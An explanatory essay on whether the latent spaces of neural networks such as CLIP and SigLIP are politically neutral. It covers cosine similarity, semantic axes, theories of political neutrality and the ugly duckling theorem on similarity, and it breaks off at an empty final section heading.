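# Is the latent space of a trained neural network politically neutral?

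## What a latent space is and how meaning is read from it

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It converts every input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers called vectors. The space that contains these vectors is the network's latent space. Search engines, image generators and, more recently, art historians compare texts and pictures by their positions in such spaces. People disagree about whether those positions are politically neutral.

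Boisnard (2026), in *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, ran 301 artworks through three networks that handle both images and text, and scored each work on a scale from "apolitical neutral" to "political engaged". In OpenAI's CLIP, all fifteen African masks he lists fell on the apolitical side. In Google's SigLIP, African masks received the two highest scores for political engagement in the collection, even though the photographs and the two phrases were the same. Perhaps the scores are just arithmetic and mean nothing until somebody interprets them, or perhaps each network has absorbed a way of looking at African art from its training data. To judge between these readings, one has to know what the scores are and how people get from them to a word like "political".

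### Layers, weights and training

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network then looks up a vector for each token. A vector that represents one input, whether a word, a sentence or an image, is called an embedding.

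From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's vectors, multiplies and adds their entries according to a fixed rule, and produces a new set. After the last layer, the network converts the result into its output, which for a language model is a probability for every token that might come next. The mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) calls the network's contents "a big pile of linear algebra" in *AI and humanity's long conversation*. An image-text model such as CLIP usually has one stack for pictures and another for texts. Both stacks produce vectors of the same length, typically 512 or 768 numbers for CLIP, so one can measure how close a picture's vector is to a sentence's.

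Training sets a neural network's weights, the numbers it uses to process inputs, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that a layer produces for one particular input, so a different photograph yields different activations from the same weights. A latent space consists of activations. Each input is a point in it, and the weights determine where that point falls. The claim that a latent space has a politics is therefore a claim about how the weights spread inputs out.

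A network's weights start out random, and its makers pick a training objective, a quantity that training is to make as small or as large as it can. For a language model, this is usually the error in predicting the next token, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. Training adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this many times. Williamson shows the effect on a small network trained on Shakespeare and prompted with "to be or not". After 200 adjustments it produces a jumble of letters, and after 2,400 it produces text that passes for Shakespeare at a glance. The positions of words like "king" and "election" in the latent space are a by-product of reducing the error, and nobody specifies them.

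### Many spaces under one name

Each layer of a network produces its own vectors, so a network has as many internal spaces as it has layers. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), therefore defines the latent space of a language model as a "family of hidden-state spaces". These spaces can differ a good deal. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for the word "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features in later layers if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

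The choice of layer can also change what an observer concludes about bias. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which philosophy students used the logit lens, a technique that converts an intermediate layer's vectors into words as if that layer were the last. One student gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly as the next word, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". Someone who saw only the output would have missed the gender stereotype. This was one prompt, the logit lens is an approximation, and the student doubted that any general conclusion followed. Still, the example is a reason to name the layer when asking what a model's latent space contains.

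Ludovica Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, goes further and argues that the term has become a folk theory, a picture that people apply to machines it no longer fits. She notes that, in the strict sense, a latent space belongs to a network with a bottleneck, a very narrow layer that all the information must pass through. The standard example is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers (three in her illustration) and then rebuilds the image from those numbers alone. The term is now commonly used in a looser sense for the vectors at any layer of any network.

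According to Schaerf, writers who use the loose sense tend to keep four assumptions that suited the strict one:

- density: every point in the space corresponds to a sensible image;
- smoothness: a small move produces a small change;
- organisation: distances match the similarities that people perceive;
- relevance: the vector settles most of what appears in the output.

She checked these against diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and found no single layer that satisfied all four. In the space of the text encoder that processes the prompt, the region between a dog and an astronomer on horseback produced an image of a room's interior. She and her colleagues also generated two images in parallel and inserted activations from one into the other, one layer at a time. Some layers controlled composition, others the objects shown,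 and others surface detail and colour, but these layers were in different places in different models.

Political readings of a latent space depend most on the assumption that the space is organised, because they treat distance as a measure of likeness. Schaerf's results show that this assumption cannot be taken for granted. The results apply less to CLIP and SigLIP, where comparisons normally use one agreed space, the final one, and where training directly adjusts the distances between images and texts.

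### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Picture each vector as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between their arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products (this sum is the dot product) and divides by the two lengths:

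cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

Practitioners commonly read cosine similarity as a degree of likeness in meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that this interpretation can fail even in very simple models. They studied linear recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. For example, a user at (2, 1) and two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) give predictions of 3 and 1. The cosine similarity of the films is 0, so they look unrelated. Tripling the first entry of every film vector and dividing the first entry of every user vector by three moves the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1).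 The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine similarity of the films rises to 0.8.

Under one common training objective nothing favours either version, and Steck and colleagues even derive a solution in which each item is similar only to itself. Another common objective makes the cosines unique, though whether they match human judgements of similarity remains open. The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but CLIP does not have this particular problem, because its training objective is itself stated in cosines. For text encoders more generally, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) argues that the reliability of cosine similarity depends on the geometry of the particular encoder, and proposes a check to run before relying on it.

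### Scoring on an axis

Closeness to a single word is a crude instrument. Word vectors from one model tend to share a large common component, so that a picture's cosine with "elegant" reflects much that has nothing to do with elegance. Researchers therefore use two opposed texts, called poles, and ask which of them an input lies nearer to. The direction from one pole to the other is a semantic axis. In Boisnard's tables the score of an image is

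score = cos(image, right pole) − cos(image, left pole)

Suppose the image vector is (0.6, 0.8), the left pole, "apolitical", is (1, 0), and the right pole, "politically engaged", is (0, 1). The image has a cosine of 0.8 with the right pole and 0.6 with the left. Its score is the difference, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which places it on the politically engaged side.

*Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) compares several other formulas. *SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) averages the vectors of several words at each pole, subtracts one average from the other to get an axis, and scores a word by the cosine between its vector and that axis. With the numbers above, the axis is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), its length is about 1.41, and the score is 0.2 / 1.41, or about 0.14. When every vector has length 1 and each pole is a single text, this formula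 and the earlier one differ only by a constant factor for a given axis, so they rank inputs in the same order and give them the same sign.

A score of zero means only that an input is equally close to both texts, and scores are often close to zero. For one mask in CLIP, the cosines are 0.139 and 0.136, so the score is −0.003. How well an axis works also depends on the wording of its poles. An and colleagues tested 100 pairs of opposed words as axes for separating positive from negative vocabulary. A randomly chosen positive word outscored a randomly chosen negative one about 92 per cent of the time with "good" and "bad" as the poles, but 67 per cent of the time with "happy" and "evil", where guessing would give 50 per cent. Adding the ten nearest words to each pole helped slightly on average.

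Comparing scores across models is harder still. In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) point out that a score of 0.2 in one model does not mean the same as 0.2 in another, because each model has its own coordinates. They compare only the order in which models rank things. By that standard, the masks' place at the top of SigLIP's ranking matters more than the fact that their scores are positive.

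A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property, such as the party of a speech's author, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the network may not use it.

Steering means changing a network's activations along a chosen direction while it runs, without changing its weights, to see how the output changes. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), an activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the change.

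### From closeness to likeness

All these techniques interpret geometry in words. Boisnard distinguishes a mathematical latent space, which contains only vectors and angles, from a semantic one, which is an interpretation of it. Anyone who has the weights and the inputs can check whether two vectors are close, but arithmetic alone cannot settle whether two things are alike, because that is a semantic claim about masks, or politics.

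The difference is easy to overlook because the formula returns a number for any input. Bux and colleagues scored plain grey models of chairs, jars and other objects on pairs such as "loud–quiet" and "sweet–sour", chosen because such words have no plausible connection with a grey shape. Every object still received a score, but the six networks in the study hardly agreed on the resulting order (an average rank correlation of 0.14, against 0.44 for pairs such as "tall–short").

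Closeness in a latent space can indicate real likeness. Training pulls images towards the texts that accompanied them, so distances in an image-text model partly record how people have described pictures. In *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood gives the example of the phrase "Unreal Engine". Adding it to a request shifts CLIP towards pictures in a glossy, cartoon-like style, because Unreal Engine is software for making video games and many pictures on the internet have its name in their captions. The dictionary sense of "unreal" plays no part, so a reader who took the closeness for a judgement about reality would be mistaken.

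Interpreting the masks' scores requires the same care. In SigLIP, some of the masks lie nearer to "political engaged" than to "apolitical neutral", and nobody disputes this geometric fact. The claim that SigLIP represents African art as political goes further. Those who call latent space neutral hold that this claim comes from the person reading the scores. Their opponents reply that training has already built part of it into the distances.

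## Four senses in which a latent space might be neutral

People who call latent space neutral do not all mean the same thing. They make at least four different claims:

- formal neutrality: vectors and distances have no meaning, and so no politics, until someone interprets them;
- indeterminacy: a latent space holds many political possibilities, and none of them is settled in advance;
- fidelity: a latent space only records how the world is;
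- neutrality among political positions: a latent space has political content but favours no side.

Each claim suggests a different reply to SigLIP's high scores for African masks. A defender of formal neutrality would answer that the scores are just numbers. A defender of the indeterminacy view would say that the politics depends on how people later use the model. A believer in fidelity might point out that many masks reached European museums through colonial rule, so the scores reflect history. Someone concerned only with whether the model takes sides could reply that calling a mask political favours no party. Evidence against one of these replies may not count against the others.

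### Formal neutrality

The best case for formal neutrality starts from the fact that much of a latent space can change without changing the network's behavior. Suppose an image has the vector (1, 1), the text "politically engaged" has (1, 0) and the text "apolitical" has (0, 1). The image has a cosine of 0.71 with each text, so its score on the axis between them is 0.

Rotating the whole space by a quarter turn moves the image to (−1, 1), "engaged" to (0, 1) and "apolitical" to (−1, 0). The coordinates change, but the angles and their cosines stay the same. A single coordinate therefore has no meaning of its own. Nobody could call the seventh number in a list the political one, because a rotation could spread its content over the other numbers without changing any comparison.

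Stretching is more disruptive. Doubling the first coordinate of every vector moves the image to (2, 1) and "engaged" to (2, 0), which raises their cosine from 0.71 to 0.89. Halving the first coordinate instead puts the image on the apolitical side.

| Change to the space | Cosine with "engaged" | Cosine with "apolitical" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Quarter turn | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
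| First coordinate doubled | 0.894 | 0.447 | +0.447 |
| First coordinate halved | 0.447 | 0.894 | −0.447 |

None of these changes loses information, because each can be undone. The next layer can also compensate for them. If it computed 3x + y from the coordinates x and y, it can compute 1.5x + y after the doubling and still get 4 for the image. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs for every input and still place the same image on opposite sides of a political axis. The same freedom to change coordinates without changing outputs allowed the two films in Steck and colleagues' recommender to change from unrelated to similar.

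This argument works only where nothing singles out one geometry, and CLIP's training objective does single one out. It rewards a high cosine between an image and its own caption and a low cosine between that image and other captions. Applications of CLIP also rely on cosines, as when a search engine ranks pictures by their closeness to a query. Rotating the image and text vectors together would preserve the cosines, but stretching the space would change them, and with them the training error. For a related reason, Boisnard does not regard the step from closeness to likeness as arbitrary.

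In the inner layers of a language model, by contrast, stretching the vectors makes no difference to the training objective if later weights cancel the stretch, because the objective depends only on the output probabilities. The cosine between two inner vectors may therefore be an accident of one arrangement among many that would produce the same output. Some stretches can't be cancelled this way because they would disturb other steps in the network, such as rescaling each vector to a standard size. Still, anyone who relies on cosines in these layers needs a reason for choosing that measure.

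Stretching the space leaves some of its properties unchanged. If a straight line separated the vectors of left-wing speeches from those of right-wing speeches before the stretching, a straight line still separates them afterwards, and a probe can still find it. For inner layers, the claim that party membership can be read from the vectors is therefore safer than claims about which speeches lie closer together.

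A vote tally is also only numbers, and it means nothing to someone who does not know what they count, but elections are still political. Whether a latent space is politically neutral likewise depends partly on how its numbers arose and what people do with them, and formal neutrality does not settle either question.

### Indeterminacy

The artist Grégory Chatonsky published *L'espace latent comme commun sans communauté* ("Latent space as a common without community") in November 2022. Boisnard quotes him describing latent space as "a common without a constituted politics, but with a politics forever deferred". A common is a resource that many people share, such as a village pasture, and normally a community makes rules for its use. The pictures and texts used to train a network come from a great many people who form no such community. On this view, latent space has a politics only as a possibility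 that nobody has settled.

In another post, Chatonsky objects to the common idea that "latent" means hidden. On that view, a network is a black box containing a secret, which a critic can bring out by translating the network's statistics and biases into words or charts. Chatonsky calls this attitude paranoid because it assumes that meaning is everywhere and only has to be revealed. For him, latency means that meaning is contingent, arising in the encounter with the material, and could have turned out otherwise. The objection applies to semantic axes, because using them to measure a network's politics assumes that the politics is already there.

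Chatonsky and Citton (2026) give an example in *The Fourth Memory*. In August 2023 the producer Lnkhey used free software to clone the voice of the singer Angèle and released a remix in which she appears to sing a song she had never performed. Several million people listened. Angèle replied on TikTok that she found the technology wild and feared for her job, and she mimed to the recording. Chatonsky and Citton argue that the song had already existed as a statistical possibility. Whether it was a theft, a tribute or a joke depended on what the producer, the audience and Angèle made of it, and the vectors did not determine the answer. The same argument can be made about political material, since the same language model can write a speech for a party and one for its opponents.

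Boisnard accepts that latent spaces contain unrealised possibilities but rejects what he calls homogeneous indeterminacy, the idea that every latent space is equally open in every direction. He concludes from the disagreements among his three models that political tendencies form differently in each model, depending on its data and architecture.

Chatonsky later called latent space "massively, almost monstrously causal" in *L'espace latent et la causalité / Latent Space and Causality*. The weights determine each step in making an image, billions of examples determine the weights, and people decide how to select the examples and adjust the model afterwards. He includes the workers who label data among those who shaped the space. His 2025 slides, *VECTOFASCIME 2*, describe a new kind of fascism that exploits the logic of latent space for political ends. *Vectofascism* (2026) develops the idea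 and treats converting people and groups into vectors as itself a political process.

These positions are compatible if causes can shape a space without fixing what people will do with it. Chatonsky, in *L'imagination "DE" l'espace latent / The imagination "OF" the latent space*, argues that nobody can work out the consequences of a neural network from its technical workings alone, because people and infrastructures absorb those workings and change in ways no one can calculate. Similarly, the result of throwing a loaded die is open even though the die favours one number. Chatonsky emphasises the open result and Boisnard the loading. Indeterminacy is therefore a good argument against the idea that a latent space has one fixed political message, but a poor argument that it treats all possibilities alike.

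It also suits image generation better than scoring a mask with CLIP. A person generating images can change the prompt, start again from different random noise and decide when to stop. With CLIP, the user chooses the two phrases, but after that the result is the same every time.

### Fidelity

Louise Amoore and her co-authors (2024), who criticize the fidelity claim, describe it as the promise of a model that has learned "how the world works" and can therefore respond to situations absent from its training. Supporters argue that a network predicts text well only if it picks up regularities, many of which exist in text because they exist in the world. If most nurses in a country are women, a network that places "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he" has learned a fact about employment. People may dislike the fact, but recording it is no more partisan than taking a census. Supporters can add that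 separately trained networks often come to resemble one another, as one would expect if they were all recording the same world.

This defence requires both that the record is accurate and that an accurate record is neutral. The first claim is doubtful because networks learn mostly from descriptions, and people describe things selectively. As the "Unreal Engine" example suggests, a space could be perfectly faithful to its captions and still misrepresent what they describe.

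The second step fails whenever a record is used to guide action. A census taker who counts nurses does not recommend whom a hospital should hire, but a program that ranks applicants by their closeness to "nurse" does something very similar. The more faithfully its space reproduces past employment, the more strongly the ranking favours women. Amoore and her co-authors see this move from description to decision as part of the politics of generative AI, because a model that is supposed to answer every new input is also supposed to provide a way of acting on situations nobody has met before.

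### Neutrality among political positions

A latent space might contain detailed information about parties and ideologies without favouring any of them, just as a referee can know everything about two teams and still treat them equally. This sense is the closest to what people usually mean by political neutrality. Someone who claims neutrality in this sense also concedes the most to those who deny it, since they accept that the space has political content.

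John Rawls, writing about the state, distinguished three kinds of neutrality. A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without relying on contested moral values. Neutrality of aim means that the state does not set out to advance one comprehensive doctrine, or general view of life and of right and wrong, over another (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, 2025). Neutrality of effect means that institutions do not in fact help some doctrines gain followers at the expense of others. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), Rawls held that no state could satisfy all three, and that neutrality of effect was impossible, since institutions such as schools inevitably influence which views flourish.

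The distinction carries over, at least roughly, to neural networks, whose training can be loosely neutral in procedure and aim but not in effect. Suppose a company trains a language model on 1,000 political articles, 900 from one party and 100 from another, because those were the articles it could find. The company has no wish to favour anyone, and the training procedure applies the same rule to every article regardless of party. But the first party's articles count nine times as much in the total error, so the model will probably learn to predict that party's language better.

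The distinction between aim and effect matters for Boisnard's argument because he describes political categories that emerge without anyone intending them. A developer who replies that nobody set out to politicise African art does not answer his complaint, which is about the effect.

Joseph Raz reached a similar conclusion about effects. According to Dai and Xiao, he held that a state cannot be neutral about the ideals people will adopt in future, because any serious political morality changes the prospects of different ways of life. But he thought neutrality "can be a matter of degree". If the company replaced its collection with 600 articles from one party and 400 from the other, the model would still lean, though presumably less.

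Treating neutrality as a matter of degree makes it a practical goal, but it requires a baseline. Should the company aim for the same number of articles for each party, or a number proportional to each party's votes? Should it count a party with no seats? Parties will answer these questions differently, and each can defend its answer as neutral.

### Approximate neutrality, outside and inside the network

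Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. The midpoint between left and right is still a political position, a moderate one. Inaction tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because effects are uncertain and intentions are hard to know. Neutrality is also technically difficult because training data and the people who rate a model's answers introduce biases, and because a language model generates words partly at random, so it can be balanced on average but one-sided in a particular answer.

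These arguments are not equally strong. Neutrality can exist even if it is difficult to verify. The point about the middle counts against treating a score of zero on a left–right axis as proof of neutrality, but not against neutrality in the sense of applying one rule to both sides, as a referee does. The argument from values is harder to answer. Fisher and colleagues allow that a limited form of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance. In this form, the justification of a principle does not presuppose that one way of life is best.

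"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible" follows Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree and proposes eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system and one to all the AI systems in use. The paper writes M for a system and M(x) for its output on an input x. The last column of the table extends the paper's scheme to latent space.

| Level | Approximation | What it requires | Could it apply to internal representations? |
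|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | M(x) is empty | No |
| Output | Avoidance | M(x) stays at some distance from the answer the user wants | No |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | M(x) contains all reasonable viewpoints | Only loosely: the space would have to represent each viewpoint distinctly |
| Output | Output transparency | Each answer comes with a description of its bias | No |
| System | Uniform neutrality | M(x) stays about the same whoever the user is | Yes, with a suitable measure of sameness |
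| System | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares that user's bias | Yes, if developers adjust the weights for each user |
| System | System transparency | The system comes with a description of its biases | Yes, if the description covers internal vectors |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Different systems give sufficiently varied answers | Yes, if one can compare their spaces |

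Refusals show most clearly that a model's outputs can be neutral when its representations are not. A model that declines to discuss abortion has still converted the question into vectors, and those vectors may separate the two sides as sharply as they did before the model was trained to refuse.

Uniform neutrality seems the easiest sense to apply to a latent space. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a user who asks where to register to vote should get an equally useful answer in a liberal or a conservative state. The internal version would require the activations to be about the same in both cases, but this runs into the stretching problem again. If the two sets of activations differed mainly in one coordinate, a developer could shrink that coordinate a thousandfold and have the next layer multiply it by a thousand. The activations would then look almost identical, but the model would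 behave exactly as before. A better test would check whether a probe can still tell which kind of state the user is in, and whether the difference in activations affects the answer.

Fisher and colleagues tested how four models, all now old, handled political questions. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 per cent of its answers to political opinion questions, while Llama 3.3 took a side without acknowledging it in 8.1 per cent and DeepSeek's R1 in about 21 per cent. GPT-4o also sorted the answers into categories, and human checks of a small sample agreed with it 75 per cent of the time, so small differences deserve little weight. The study examined only what the models wrote, so even a perfect result would not have shown that their latent spaces were neutral.

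Governments have taken the same approach. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers were not to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user had asked for them or could readily see them. In Rawls's terms this is mainly neutrality of aim, and the exception for visible judgements resembles output transparency. The first principle is close to the fidelity claim. The two principles can conflict because, as Fisher and colleagues note, the quality of information may differ between political camps, so giving every camp equal space may mean including less reliable material. Neither principle set a standard for how a model arranges parties or ideologies in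 its internal vectors.

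## Why similarity requires giving some properties more weight

A latent space might be called neutral if it compared its inputs without treating any property as more important than another. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that such comparisons are useless, because they make every pair of things equally similar. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling. If every shared property counts equally, a swan is as similar to an ugly duckling as it is to another swan.

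### Counting every property equally

In the theorem, every set of objects defines a property, that of belonging to the set. Among n objects, any two different ones therefore share exactly 2^(n−2) properties.

Suppose a gallery holds a mask, an election poster and a landscape painting. These three works form eight possible sets, including the empty set, and each set can be given a description that fits only its members.

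| Set | Description | Pairs that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Is made of ice | None |
| Mask | Is carved from wood | None |
| Poster | Has writing on it | None |
| Landscape | Shows a river | None |
| Mask, poster | Was made for a public event | Mask and poster |
| Mask, landscape | Has no writing on it | Mask and landscape |
| Poster, landscape | Is flat | Poster and landscape |
| All three | Hangs in this gallery | All three pairs |

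Each pair shares two properties, which is 2^(3−2). With n objects, a set that contains both the mask and the poster can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects, so there are 2^(n−2) such sets. The count is the same for any other pair. In Boisnard's collection of 301 artworks, any two works share 2^299 properties, whether both are African masks or only one is.

Counting differences as well doesn't help. The mask has two properties that the poster lacks, and the poster has two that the mask lacks. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson, 2022) illustrates the problem by measuring resemblance as the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one of the two things has. This is 2/6, or one third, for the mask and the poster, and one third for every other pair in any finite collection.

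The same thing happens with vectors. Each work's vector has eight numbers, one per set, with a 1 if the work belongs to the set and a 0 if it doesn't. Every work belongs to four sets, so every vector has length 2. Every pair of vectors has a dot product of 2, so every cosine is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5, and a search engine could not rank the works by similarity. If the phrases "apolitical" and "politically engaged" were also objects in the collection, every artwork would be equally close to both and would score zero.

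Now suppose that someone cares about flatness and counts it four times. The poster and the landscape share a total of 5, while the other pairs still share 2. In the vectors, this amounts to doubling the entry for "flat". The cosine of the poster and the landscape rises to 0.71, and the mask's cosine with either of them falls to 0.38. Someone who instead counts "was made for a public event" four times makes the mask and the poster the closest pair. The works themselves have not changed. (A weight here is the importance of a property in a comparison, which is different from a network's weights.)

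Watanabe concluded that some properties must have more weight than others. *Four Cubes* (2020) objects that this is a rule of thumb, not a proper corollary of a mathematical theorem. The objection is fair about the choice of weights, which the theorem doesn't determine. But the theorem does imply that the weights must be unequal, because equal weights make all pairs equally similar.

Similarity requires giving some properties more weight even in networks that never count sets. We can rewrite any table of similarities as weights on sets. The set {mask, poster} gets a weight equal to the similarity of the mask and the poster, the other pairs get weights in the same way, and larger sets get a weight of zero. (Cosines first need 1 added to each so that none is negative.) This only redescribes the similarities, and the network need not use those properties internally. Still, if some pairs in its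 latent space are closer than others, the corresponding weights are unequal, an inequality called differential salience.

### Shorter lists of properties

Even if we compare artworks by a few basic features instead of by arbitrary sets, the result depends on which features we choose. If the features are "flat" and "has no writing", the mask and the landscape agree on one, since neither has writing, while the mask and the poster agree on neither. If the features are "flat" and "made for a public event", the mask and the poster agree on one, since both were made for a public event, while the mask and the landscape agree on neither.

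Neither list is logically more basic than the other. In this gallery, a work was made for a public event exactly when it is not both flat and free of writing, so the features on the second list can be defined using those on the first, and vice versa. Choosing which features to treat as basic therefore already gives those features more weight.

*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) classes both the ugly duckling theorem and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle as cases of "logico-linguistic" relativity. "Grue" is an invented word for things that are green if examined before some date and blue otherwise. In both cases, the conclusion depends on which words one treats as basic.

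Blumson considers more principled ways to avoid the problem. Philosophers often state it for an infinite number of properties, which makes it look like a puzzle about infinity. That version needs extra assumptions, such as that joining any infinite list of properties with "or" makes another property. But the problem still arises for a finite number of properties if we reject those assumptions.

The argument also works without treating sets as properties. Blumson derives the result from descriptions that can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". For a roll of a die there are 2^6, or 64, such descriptions, including "lands on an even number". Each outcome fits 32 of them and any two outcomes share 16, so a one is as much like a two as it is like a six.

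A more promising idea, which philosophers call a sparse view, is that only some descriptions pick out real properties, but Blumson shows that several versions of it fail. If every property that at least one thing has counts as real, the list is still too long, and every pair still gets a similarity score of one third. If only the most specific descriptions count, each thing has just one property, and two different things share none.

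David Armstrong's influential view lies between these extremes. He accepted "wooden and old" as a property if something is both, but rejected properties formed with "or" or "not". Suppose the mask is wooden and old, and that both are properties, so "wooden and old" is a property too. But "wooden" is logically equivalent to "wooden, or both wooden and old", which joins two properties with "or". Armstrong's rules therefore allow "wooden" as a property only if it is the same property as "wooden and old". By the same reasoning, "old" is also that property. Each thing therefore has only one property, and the resemblance between any two different things is zero.

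This argument treats equivalent descriptions as one property. Blumson defends that choice by arguing that counting "three-sided" and "three-angled" separately would count a single likeness twice. He doesn't claim to have refuted every sparse view, on which only some properties are real. But even if a sparse view succeeded, it would be a special case of weighting, in which the real properties get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0.

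Blumson therefore gives up the idea that resemblance is a count, and looks for rules that sensible weights should obey. He writes the weight of a property as 1 − p, where p is its "peculiarity", and requires for incompatible properties a and b that

p(a or b) ≥ p(a) + p(b)

Suppose red, orange, yellow and purple each have a peculiarity of 0.1. If peculiarities added up as probabilities do, "red or orange" and "yellow or purple" would both have a peculiarity of 0.2 and so the same weight. Blumson's rule allows "yellow or purple" to have a peculiarity of 0.5, and therefore less weight than "red or orange". This fits the fact that red things look more like orange things than yellow things look like purple ones. The rule limits the possible weights but doesn't determine them, and some difficulties with infinite collections remain.

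### Naming the respects

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman (1972) used the same arithmetic to attack the notion of similarity. If shared properties count according to their importance, he argued, then similarity is as unstable as importance, which he called "a highly volatile matter". At an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going.

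Goodman also imagined three glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water dyed red with a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person would group the first with the third because both contain water.

Goodman argues that "these two are similar" is as incomplete as "this is to the left", because it doesn't specify in what respect they are similar. Once the respect is specified, the word "similar" becomes redundant, because saying that two bags are similar in both being heavy just means that both are heavy.

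A semantic axis specifies the respect in which pictures are compared, in Boisnard's case political engagement, so it partly meets Goodman's demand. But the network already determines which visible features bring a picture closer to one pole or the other.

Many psychological theories of memory and classification rely on similarity, so psychologists had reason to resist Goodman's conclusion. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that similarity is flexible but argue that it varies systematically, because comparing things helps to determine the respects in which they are judged similar. They describe an experiment in which Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 per cent chose Sweden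 and 60 per cent chose Hungary.

People give more weight to properties that divide the available options into groups. With Poland on the list, the natural division was between communist and non-communist countries, so people grouped Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, geography became more useful, so people gave less weight to the political division and grouped Austria with Hungary.

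An image-text model such as CLIP computes each picture's embedding separately, so adding a third picture to a collection doesn't change the cosine between the first two. People adjust how they weight properties for each comparison, whereas training fixes CLIP's weighting in advance. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, but people in another of Tversky's studies rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

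Medin and colleagues also answer the objection that similarity is redundant. Judgements of similarity usually combine many properties, so they help people guess unknown ones. Someone who meets an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake has reason to be careful, even if they cannot list every relevant resemblance.

People agree fairly well when they rate similarities, which suggests that the notion isn't hopelessly vague. Critics could reply, as Medin and colleagues acknowledge, that researchers and participants have a "hidden contract" in which both notice the same features, so a weighting they share looks like an objective fact. Likewise, if the similarities in a network's latent space seem natural to its users, that may only be because they share the habits of the people who wrote its training captions.

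### Whether one weighting could be correct

Goodman's examples show that people weigh properties differently, but not that every weighting is equally good. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis distinguished natural properties from the enormous number of others. Dorr and Hawthorne (2011), in *Natural Properties*, list the roles such properties are supposed to play. Two are that more natural properties contribute more to similarity, and that finding out which natural properties things have is a task for empirical research.

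Someone who believes in natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature whatever people's interests, can therefore accept Watanabe's theorem. The theorem shows what happens if all properties count equally, and on this view they don't. In Goodman's example, chemistry, rather than logic alone, shows that the thirsty person's grouping tracks a real kind, water, while the grouping by colour tracks a superficial feature.

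This reply is good for water but weaker for artworks. Lewis's clearest examples of natural properties came from physics, such as mass and charge, and Blumson points out that ordinary objects don't typically resemble one another in those respects. A believer in natural kinds would have to explain how nature determines the correct weight for a property such as "made for a public event" or "politically engaged".

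*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) proposes weighting properties by simplicity. Each property's weight depends on the length of a computer program that picks out the things that have it. In one version the weight is 2^(−length), so a 3-bit program contributes 1/8 and a 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024. A parameter controls how strongly short programs dominate, and ignoring length brings back Watanabe's result. This weighting is less arbitrary than a personal preference, but someone still has to set the parameter and choose the programming language, which affects the lengths.

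A network's success does not prove that it gives each property the correct weight. Šekrst and Skansi (2022), in *Machine learning and essentialism*, argue that when people label the training examples, the categories come from the labels and need not match any division in nature. They also cite a program that recognised horses by detecting a copyright watermark on the horse pictures. Giving the watermark a lot of weight worked for that collection, but the watermark has nothing to do with horses.

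### From weighted to political

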